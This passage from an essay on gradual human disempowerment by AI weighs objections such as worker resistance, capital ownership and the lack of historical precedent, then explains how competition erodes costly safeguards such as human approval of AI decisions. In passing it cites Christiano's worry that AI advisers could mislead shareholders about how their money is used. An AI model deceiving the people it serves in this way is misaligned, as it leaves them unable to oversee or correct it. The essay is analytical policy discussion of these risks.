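Gradual change gives people time to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for including feedback that makes the problem worse but leaving out feedback that limits it. He thinks a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. The Luddites destroyed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI.

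He is probably right that people would fight back, but this doesn't show that they would win. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form a rival political bloc to defend it. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so workers have the most power before AI can replace them, when the danger may still seem remote. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to make later protests less effective.

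People might keep their influence by owning the companies, chips and land that AI systems use. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people prosperous, but they cite Beren Millidge's argument that it would not keep them in power. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many stayed rich, so the example fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment. Christiano worries that shareholders would own more and more on paper while AI advisers misled them about how their money was used. Ownership also does little for people who have no capital, unless the government gives them some.

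The hardest objection to answer is that nothing like this has ever happened. Hanson thinks the burden of argument is on anyone who claims AI is radically different from other agents. Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial precedent in states that live on oil revenue. These states can depend less on their citizens and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions came before the oil and its citizens still work and pay taxes.

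The forecast that AI will replace nearly all human work is also contested. If Jones is right about weak links, some human work could remain essential for a long time, and the people who do it would keep some power. That might not protect everyone else, since a government that needed only a tenth of its citizens could ignore the rest. Nobody has a good estimate of how much work AI would have to take over before this became a danger.

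### Why competition makes restraint harder

Competition makes it harder for one company to win everything, because others copy its methods and try to take its customers. It also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose ten companies agree to have a person approve every important decision their AIs make, which is slow and expensive. If each company has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping the agreement for a year, there is only a 35 percent chance that all ten will keep it. With two companies, the chance would be 81 percent. Once one company breaks the agreement and starts taking the others' customers, they have a reason to break it too. A company with no close rivals could accept the delay without losing customers to competitors, but nobody could force it to.

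Kulveit and colleagues expect the same problem with most limits on AI, because the more a safeguard costs, the more companies and governments gain by getting around it. If some countries gave up some of the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the strongest economies might be in the countries where people had the least control. Christiano likewise expects any state that really slows down to fall behind economically and militarily. Voluntary pauses like those of 2026 have the same weakness, since a company that stops for long gives its rivals time to overtake it.

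A law that binds every company removes the disadvantage within one country, and a treaty could do the same between countries. But somebody would have to detect violations and stop them, even when the violator was a powerful state. Whoever did this would hold some of the concentrated power that competition was supposed to prevent, and would probably rely on AI to monitor compliance.
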